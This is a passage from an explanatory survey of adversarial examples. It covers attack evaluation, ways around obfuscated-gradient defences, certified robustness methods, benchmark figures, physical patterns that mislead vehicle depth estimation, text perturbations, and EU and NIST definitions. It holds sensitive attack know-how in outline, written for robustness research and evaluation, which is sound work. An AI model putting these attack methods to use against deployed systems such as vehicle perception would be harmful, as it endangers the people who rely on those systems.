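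Anyone can check a successful attack by measuring the distance between the original and perturbed images and running the classifier on both. A failed attack doesn't prove that the ball contains no adversarial example, because the search may have missed one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender therefore has to show that no attack can work, while one working attack is enough to break the defence.

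Defensive distillation, for example, made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. It trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier network instead of on the labels. This cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks for the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances, and these found adversarial examples for 100% of the images.

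Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, as Salvatore and colleagues point out.

### Raising the radius until the attack has to succeed

Since every input is vulnerable when the radius is unlimited, a very large radius can be used to test an attack. For images in L-infinity, a radius of 1 is enough. A sound attack must then change the prediction on every image, unless the classifier gives all images the same label. If the attack succeeds on only 80% of images, it has missed adversarial examples for the other 20%, and its failures at a radius of 8/255 are poor evidence of robustness.

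The search that gets stuck at (0.5, 0.5) fails this test. It finds no adversarial example at any radius, although the ball of radius 0.5 contains the image (1, 0), which has a score of −0.7.

A radius of 0.5 is enough to test an attack, because every ball then contains the grey image, which limits true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes to 10%. If an attack leaves 20% of the images correctly labelled, it has missed adversarial examples for at least half of those images.

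Athalye and colleagues include this test in a list of signs that an attack is weak. Another sign on their list is a success rate that doesn't rise with the radius. The rate should never fall. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 images at 4/255 and on 55 at 8/255, it has missed adversarial examples for at least five images at the larger radius, because the 60 perturbations it found at 4/255 are still allowed. An evaluator can correct the rate by counting every success at the larger radii too, but should also ask why the attack got worse.

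The remaining signs compare different attacks:

- A single step succeeds more often than many small steps.
- An attack without access to the network's weights and gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- Trying 100,000 or more random points in the ball finds an adversarial example where following the gradient doesn't.

The radius tests can show that an attack is weak but not that it is strong. For example, an attack could replace the image with a photograph of another class whenever the radius allows. It would pass the tests because its success rate would never fall as the radius grew and would reach 100% at radius 1, but it would find almost no adversarial examples at radius 8/255.

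### Seven defences with unusable gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose creators claimed robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker. They found three causes and a way around each:

- Some defences process the image in a way that has no useful slope, for example by rounding. The attacker runs the defence normally to get the output, but computes the gradient as if the processing had left the image unchanged.
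- Others change the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages it over many runs.
- Others pass the image through a very long chain of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker rewrites the search in terms of other variables, for which the gradient is usable.

With these methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly, at the radii where each was claimed to be robust. Accuracy fell to 0% for four defences, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the seventh. Some of the seven were meant to be combined with adversarial training, but these figures are for each defence alone. Of the two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients, Madry and colleagues' adversarial training still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031, and a related method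 had 15% at 0.015.

Evaluators have since settled on a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. Its settings are fixed, so nobody can weaken it by choosing bad ones. The 2026 paper *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* lists its four parts: two versions of projected gradient ascent that adjust their own step size, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradient. A fixed set can still miss a weakness specific to one defence, so RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, treats AutoAttack and attacks designed for a particular defence as complementary.

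### Proving that a ball is clean

A ball contains no adversarial example if the current label's score stays above every other label's score throughout the ball. To prove this, a verifier takes each other label in turn and searches the ball for the smallest value of the current label's score minus that label's score. The proof succeeds if all these minimums are positive.

Exact verification finds the true minimum. In a network built from ReLU units, each unit outputs z = max(0, a), so it is either off (z = 0) or on (z = a). If l and u are limits on a, with l < 0 < u, a verifier can write the unit as

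z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ us, z ≤ a − l(1 − s), where s is 0 or 1

Setting s = 0 forces z to be 0, and s = 1 forces it to be a. The rest of the network is linear, so a standard solver for mixed integer programs can find the minimum over an L-infinity ball. The solver either proves that the ball contains no adversarial example or returns one. This can be difficult because n undecided units have up to 2^n combinations of on and off.

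Interval bound propagation is much faster but less precise. It replaces every signal in the network with a range, and pushes the ranges through one layer at a time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* gives the formulas. In that 2026 paper, a range with centre μ and half-width ρ passes through a linear layer with weights W and bias b as follows:

new centre = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W|ρ

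where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is applied to both ends of the range.

In the two-pixel network with r = 0.1, each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Both u and v then lie between 0 and 0.2, which gives a lower bound on the score of 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. The true minimum is 0.1, so the ball contains no adversarial example, but the method can't prove this because it ignores the fact that u and v can't both be positive. The proof works only for radii below 0.075, half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

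Linear bounds keep some of this information. Between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, a) is never above the line a/2 + 0.1. Applied to u and v, this gives

u + v ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.1 + (x₂ − x₁)/2 + 0.1 = 0.2

The lowest score is therefore at least 0.1, so the ball contains no adversarial example. Splitting the ball into a part where x₁ ≥ x₂ and a part where x₁ < x₂ gives the same answer. One of the two units is off in each part, so even the interval method gives a minimum of 0.1. Splitting the problem like this, and again where the bounds are still too loose, is called branch and bound.

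The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and uses mixed integer programming for smaller networks, as Ladner and colleagues describe. It still sometimes fails to reach a result on large networks. On a vision transformer benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), it proved 125 of 200 properties, found no counterexamples, and left the other 75 undecided. On a traffic-sign benchmark, it found 43 counterexamples and proved no properties.

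Other certificates use a Lipschitz constant K, a limit on the score's rate of change like the one Leino and colleagues used. If a two-label network has score f(x), no point closer to x than |f(x)|/K can have the other label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) stresses that this check takes little compute, since a network with a known K needs only one ordinary run per image.

Multiplying the layers' limits often gives a K that is much too large. In the two-pixel network, the first layer can stretch an L2 distance by a factor of 2 and the last by √2, so K = 2.83 and the proof covers a radius of 0.106, half the true L2 distance to the boundary (0.212). Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reduce this gap by building the network mainly from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a signal without stretching it. Each layer, and therefore the whole network, then has a limit of 1. They trained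 such networks with up to two billion weights.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, Cohen and colleagues' method, doesn't need to look inside the network. It replaces the network with a smoothed classifier, which takes the network's most common prediction on copies of x with Gaussian noise. *RRISE* (2026) sets out the standard procedure:

1. Make n noisy copies of x, with noise of standard deviation σ, and classify each of them.
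2. Take the most common label.
3. From its share of the copies, compute a lower limit p on its true probability that holds with high confidence, such as 99.9%.
4. If p is above 1/2, certify the prediction. Otherwise give no certificate.

The certified L2 radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". The lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.89, and Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, so R is about 0.61.

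The formula works because noise smooths the classifier. Moving x by an L2 distance t can lower Φ⁻¹ of the label's probability by at most t/σ, however irregular the original network is. This value starts at 1.23, so "cat" keeps a majority until x has moved at least 0.61, when the value could reach 0 and the probability 1/2.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit is only 0.9993, so R can't exceed 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the maximum is 3.8σ. This explains a sudden drop in the results of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is 35.30% at radius 0.75 and 0% at radius 1. At that noise level, 10,000 copies can't certify any radius above 0.80, so the 0% doesn't mean that anyone found adversarial examples at radius 1.

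More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. With σ = 1, certified accuracy at radius 1 is 19.34%, but the smoothed classifier is right on only 47.98% of unaltered images. Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to set σ for each image. They prove that the certificate remains valid if this σ is the same throughout the certified ball. On ImageNet, however, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better at every radius they list up to 1.5.

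The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Suppose the original network predicts "cat" everywhere except in a tiny region next to x, where it predicts "dog". Almost all noisy copies of x miss that region, so the certified radius is large, yet the original network has an adversarial example very close to x. Getting the guarantee therefore requires using the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times per image. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, 0.1% per image in the example.

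### A constant prediction can be wrong

All of these methods can prove local robustness, which Izza and Marques-Silva define as a constant prediction throughout the ball. Such a proof rules out adversarial examples under the prediction-change definition, but the prediction may still be wrong.

Hu and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of inputs on which the model is both correct and provably robust. The inputs counted in this share have no adversarial examples in their balls under the corrupted-instance definition. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) builds the true label into the proof by bounding the differences between that label's score and all the others. These certificates rule out error-region examples only if the true label is the same throughout the ball.

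Even a constant classifier can certify all its correct answers, so *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends always reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy.

### The best current figures

The July 2026 survey *VanillaBench* lists the highest robust accuracies on RobustBench, measured with AutoAttack. The newest network on the leaderboard was from 2024.

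| Data | Metric and radius | Robust accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks are currently the leading methods for proofs in L2, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The Lipschitz figures below come from Hu and colleagues. The smoothing figures are from Sun and colleagues, who used smoothed classifiers with a fixed σ as a baseline.

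| Data | L2 radius | Method | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | Lipschitz | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | Lipschitz | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing | 57.0% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | Smoothing | 64.4% | 74.4% |
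| ImageNet | 1 | Lipschitz | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | Smoothing | 52.4% | 74.4% |

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images at radius 1 as the Lipschitz network does. But it takes thousands of runs per image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. On CIFAR-10, certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies took Sun and colleagues about 14 seconds on a single graphics card.

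A network's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, and its certified accuracy is a lower limit. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5, the best figures are 87.28% under attack and 57.0% certified. These figures come from different networks, so neither network's true robust accuracy has to lie between them. For a single network, the gap between the two limits is the share of images for which the attack found no adversarial example and the proof failed.

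L2 certificates are of little use for L-infinity balls of the usual radius. To cover the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an L2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74. At 1.75, Sun and colleagues' method certifies 8.83% of the images. On ImageNet at 4/255, the L2 radius would have to be 6.1, but the largest that can be certified from 10,000 noisy copies with σ = 1 is 3.2. Interval and linear bounds apply to the L-infinity ball directly, so they don't need this conversion.

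### Auditing the evaluation

Recent work tries to find weaknesses that a single robust accuracy figure doesn't show. *Auto-ART* automates some of the checks for weak attacks. Before scoring a network, it looks for signs of unusable gradients, including a gap in results between attacks with and without access to the network's internals. It then tests the network at several radii in the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms.

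*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) tests how a training method treats its hardest cases. The auditor gives a few training images a wrong label, trains the network on them along with the rest, and keeps the images (the canaries) that the network has learned to mislabel. A search then looks for a perturbation that brings back the true label. To choose the canaries, the auditor first trains a reference network on the correct labels and computes

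m(x) − r‖∇m(x)‖₁

where m(x) is the true label's score minus the highest other score. This is the dual-norm estimate of the lowest margin in the L-infinity ball, and the auditor picks the images for which it is smallest.

The test used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with canaries making up 1% of the training set. Within a radius of 8/255, the search restored the true label for 91.10% of the canaries, while an ordinary attack on correctly labelled images succeeded 36.82% of the time. The difference shows how far an average success rate can be from the rate on particular images. It isn't a fair measure of how much standard tests overstate robustness, because the auditor chose canaries that were likely to be near a decision boundary and the network had learned the wrong labels for them.

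If a perturbation changes the network's prediction on a canary from the false label "dog" to the correct label "cat", the result is an adversarial example under the prediction-change definition. It is not one under the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions, because the network's error was on the original canary and the perturbation corrects it. A network that a small perturbation can correct may even be preferable to one that keeps predicting the false label.

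The canary study also distinguishes between the evidence needed to refute different claims. A single adversarial example inside a certified ball refutes that certificate, but it doesn't refute a robust accuracy of 75%, which already allows for the attack succeeding on a quarter of the images. Challenging that figure requires a stronger attack that lowers it on the same test set.

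## Definitions that do without a norm ball

Searches and proofs cover only the chosen ball, and many mistakes lie outside it. A new photograph of a cat isn't a small change to any test image, but a network that labels it "dog" is still wrong. A definition that includes such mistakes has to allow changes of any size. A change of prediction is then trivial to find, because any photograph that the network labels differently provides one, so the definition has to require a wrong label instead, such as "dog" for a picture that clearly shows a cat.

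### Any input, but a clear mistake

This is the error-region definition with an unlimited radius. When the ball contains every input, its condition becomes

∃ x′: h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

The definition no longer includes an original image x, so the risk is either 0 or 1, and a percentage of vulnerable images is useless. An evaluator can only report whether anyone has found a mistake and how hard it was to find.

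Static and double exposures have no clear true label, so the condition needs a set U of inputs that do have one. If the classifier may also abstain (⊥), then x′ is adversarial when

x′ ∈ U and h(x′) is neither c(x′) nor ⊥

Without a norm ball, someone has to judge whether x′ belongs to U and what its true label is. Small balls avoid this by reusing the original image's label, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, but these balls contain few images. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, estimate what share of all possible images lies within 16 grey levels of one of 40,152 ImageNet test images. For grey images of 229 × 229 pixels, their formula gives about one in 10^47,354 (they mistakenly print 10^4,494). Nearly all the images outside these balls are static,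 but they also include almost every photograph that isn't in the test set.

### What real attackers have to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, with no limit on the size of any perturbation. They classify attackers by whether the attacker must start from a given input and by what the resulting input must preserve.

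| Constraint | Starting point | What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | Everything a person could notice | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The particular content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Free | A genuine appearance | An advertisement that secretly commands a voice assistant |
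| Content-constrained input | Free | A kind of content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Free | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would need indistinguishable changes. Subtle changes often help an attacker, but if they fail, the attacker can usually make a visible change instead. For example, people who watch a pirated boxing match will tolerate odd cropping. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

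The ballot study by Kamal and colleagues comes closer to a counterexample, because the voter must not notice the printed noise. The attack still fits the "non-suspicious" class better, since the voter never sees the clean ballot for comparison and the bubble only has to look like an ordinary blank one.

The simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues consider is the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Of the two *PRBench* networks described earlier, the standard one has an ordinary accuracy of 94.85%, so the attacker needs about 19 photographs on average. The adversarially trained one has an accuracy of 83.83%, so the attacker needs only about six. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that raises the ordinary error rate should count as making the system less secure, unless someone shows otherwise.

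Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees in a separate passage. How many mistakes a classifier makes on ordinary inputs matters less, on this view, than how easily and repeatably an attacker can find them. Goodfellow suggests estimating how often attackers will be present. If they supply a share q of the inputs, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × ordinary accuracy + q × robust accuracy

For the *PRBench* networks, whose robust accuracies are 0% and 46.34%, adversarial training gives the higher total once q exceeds 19%. In the paper's own comparison of three models, one defence was worthwhile if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, while another was never the best choice. The formula is a sensible way to choose between models for a particular system, but few people know q, and the result holds only if attackers stay inside the ball.

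Attackers can succeed much more often when they leave the norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues attacked Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, which had withstood many attempts within its L-infinity radius of 0.3. They changed the background freely but left every pixel within two steps of a bright stroke unchanged. Accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits remained readable. A simpler attack, which needed no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the digit at a random angle. The median number of tries before a mistake was six.

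A larger radius wouldn't solve this, because the altered backgrounds are so far from the originals that a ball large enough to include them would also include other digits. The set of images that still show a particular 7 has a complicated shape that no norm ball matches.

### Why start with a small ball

Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness in a norm ball doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they argue that a network that fails in the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This argument works whenever the attacker can use every input in the ball. For example, someone pirating a boxing match can add faint noise without spoiling the video, so they can use any mistake found in the ball.

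The argument is weaker when attackers can't set the input values directly. A camera may not pick up faint noise printed on a road sign, and a small change to a malware detector's input features may not correspond to any working program. For such systems, a change of prediction within the ball is cause for concern but doesn't prove that an attack is practical.

A small ball also isolates one kind of failure, because the object, its pose and the lighting stay the same, so an unfamiliar scene can't explain the mistake. This is useful even without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, but a deliberate search may find it.

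The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the ball as a necessary but not sufficient test that allows numerical comparisons between methods. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended it as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions trained directly on the chosen ball and didn't seem to carry over. That is a good reason not to present robustness in a ball as security, but the failures the test finds are still real.

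### Birds, bicycles and unanimous judges

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) proposed making adversarial examples from scratch. It trains a generator to produce images of a requested class, then searches the generator's inputs for an image that the target classifier labels as something else. People check that the image shows the requested class. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) trained the generator itself to fool the classifier, and used it against an MNIST classifier proven robust to small perturbations. The proofs don't cover these attacks, because a newly generated digit needn't lie in any certified ball.

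Brown and colleagues designed a public contest around this idea. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any image. The proposed rules were:

1. A defender publishes a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of clean images, so it can't simply abstain on everything.
2. Attackers get the code and the trained weights. Each team may submit up to ten images a day.
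3. At least three people say whether each image contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. The image is valid only if all of them answer "definitely yes" for one and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the image.
4. The attack succeeds if the image is valid and the classifier gives the wrong one of the two labels. Abstaining doesn't count as a mistake.

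One success breaks a defence. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money.

Unanimity makes a successful attack very hard to dispute, but it also excludes many real mistakes. For example, a classifier may call a bird behind a twig a bicycle without penalty. The rule also requires many judgements, since one team could submit 900 images in 90 days and these would need at least 2,700.

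Very robust classifiers may produce many images that judges dispute. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) found that images near the decision boundary of a robust bird-or-bicycle network had obvious features of both classes. One hesitant judge would be enough to reject such an image.

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The project's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* page lists the results as the classifier's accuracy when it may abstain on 20% of the images.

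| Classifier | Clean images | Rotations and shifts | L-infinity attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trained on ImageNet, September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three attacks make restricted changes to existing photographs, and none adapts to the defence, so the perfect scores don't show that anyone solved the unrestricted problem. Brown and colleagues had written a worthless defence that stops both norm-ball attacks by adding random noise and hiding the network's confidence. The page still describes the full contest as in preparation and reports no results from it.

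### Patches, and patterns that someone can build

A patch attack limits the area of the image that can change instead of how much the pixel values can change. Wong (2022) describes it in the lecture notes *Adversarial* as an unconstrained change within one connected region of fixed size. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224 × 224 image and can be placed in 30,625 positions (175 × 175). The attacker chooses the position and then every colour value inside the patch.

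All these patched images lie in the L0 ball of radius 2,500 pixels, but that ball also contains every image with 2,500 altered pixels anywhere. Robustness to patches is therefore a much weaker requirement than robustness throughout the L0 ball. An L-infinity certificate at 8/255 does not cover patches, because a patch can turn black pixels white.

An attack on a physical object is limited by what someone can print, paint or project, and the pattern has to work from several distances and angles. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) presents a camouflage texture that covers a whole object and makes a car's depth estimation blend the object into the background. In tests with a full driving system, the car missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

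Even plain stripes can mislead depth estimation. A stereo system has two cameras side by side, and it estimates distance from how far a point shifts between the two images. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes the calculation as choosing the shift d with the lowest matching cost C(x, d) at each pixel x. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n

so several shifts fit about equally well. Suppose the distance in metres is 500/d, as it is for cameras half a metre apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A wall 10 metres away has a shift of 50. If its stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 40 and 60 also match, and they correspond to 12.5 and 8.3 metres.

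A team led by Sara Rampazzi tested this weakness across several sensors, algorithms and AI models (University of Florida, 2026, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*). When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous car's perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Regularly spaced objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

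The team also found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. *DepthVanish* found that simple repetition inside a patch often fails. In one test, the system estimated that a patch 7 metres away was at 7.1 metres. The two findings are compatible because success depends on the pattern, its position and the system. They suggest that not every striped object is dangerous.

The definitions for classifiers need a small change here because the output is a distance, not a label. Almost any alteration of the image will shift the estimate slightly, so a change of output means little. One can instead call x′ adversarial if

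|estimated distance − true distance| > τ

where τ is the largest tolerable error. This condition refers to no original image, which suits a fence that was always striped. It also avoids the cost of human judges, because a tape measure gives the true answer.

Rampazzi's team tried to remove the cause instead of training on more striped images. They changed the traditional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns.

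### Balls made of text

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. It is a metric, so it defines balls as L2 does, and a small ball around a text contains versions of it with a few typing errors. But "the drug is now safe" and "the drug is not safe" are one edit apart. A classifier that judges whether a text calls the drug safe must answer differently for the two to be correct, so it can't be both correct and constant on every ball of radius 1.

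Synonym sets are meant to avoid this. Wong describes a method by Alzantot and colleagues that offers up to eight replacements for each word. It takes them from the word's nearest neighbours in a word-embedding space trained to keep antonyms apart. It rejects candidates that are beyond a maximum distance or that make the sentence much less likely under a language model.

A 20-word sentence with eight possible replacements for each word has 9^20 versions, or about 10^19. If at most two words may change, there are 12,321 versions, few enough to check them all. These sets aren't balls in the strict sense, because word A can be among the eight nearest neighbours of word B without B being among A's.

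Replacing a word with a synonym can still change the true label. "Hard" can mean "difficult" or "firm", for example, but only "firm" fits a mattress. Some large edits, however, leave the true label unchanged, as when spammers added a thousand harmless words to an advertisement.

Text of unlimited length also differs from images because there is no limit to how far apart two texts can be. If a classifier gives more than one label, each text is still vulnerable at some radius, but there may be no single radius that works for all texts. For example, if a filter passes only the empty message, a blocked message of 500 characters is 500 edits from a changed prediction, and one of a million characters is a million edits away.

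For language models that write free text, evaluators have largely moved from looking for changed predictions to looking for unwanted outputs. Rando and colleagues explain that a ball no longer helps because an output that a model should never produce is unwanted whatever the input was. In image classification, by contrast, the right answer depends on what the photograph shows, so replacing the cat in a photograph with a dog is not an interesting attack. For free text, the hard part is judging whether an output is unwanted, and evaluators often leave that to another language model, which can be wrong.

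### What the EU and NIST call an adversarial example

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, lists among the threats "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion. This wording is very close to the definition Gilmer and colleagues use. It requires intent and a mistake but doesn't mention an original input, a distance or a small change.

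A checkerboard that an attacker projects onto a van to make a car brake would fit this description, but a fence that happens to confuse the same car would not, because nobody designed it to. The fence falls under a different paragraph of the article, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from their surroundings. The wording also excludes a perturbation that corrects a wrong prediction, which the prediction-change definition includes.

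*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, the US standards institute. The March 2025 edition classifies evasion as a violation of a system's integrity. Its introduction uses the term "adversarial perturbations", which suggests a change to an original, but sets no maximum size. The introduction's examples are all mistakes with consequences, such as cars swerving into oncoming lanes and a system misidentifying people because of their glasses. Glasses are plainly visible, so "perturbation" there can't mean only an imperceptible change. The taxonomy excludes inaccuracy that arises without an adversary, so the striped fence would be outside its scope.

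Neither Article 15 nor the NIST introduction specifies how to test for adversarial examples. Article 15 requires only measures "where appropriate" and directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that systems complying with the EU's harmonised standards count as meeting the legal requirements, and that those standards were still in development at the time. A standard limited to small L-infinity balls would be easy to apply but would miss the checkerboard on the van.
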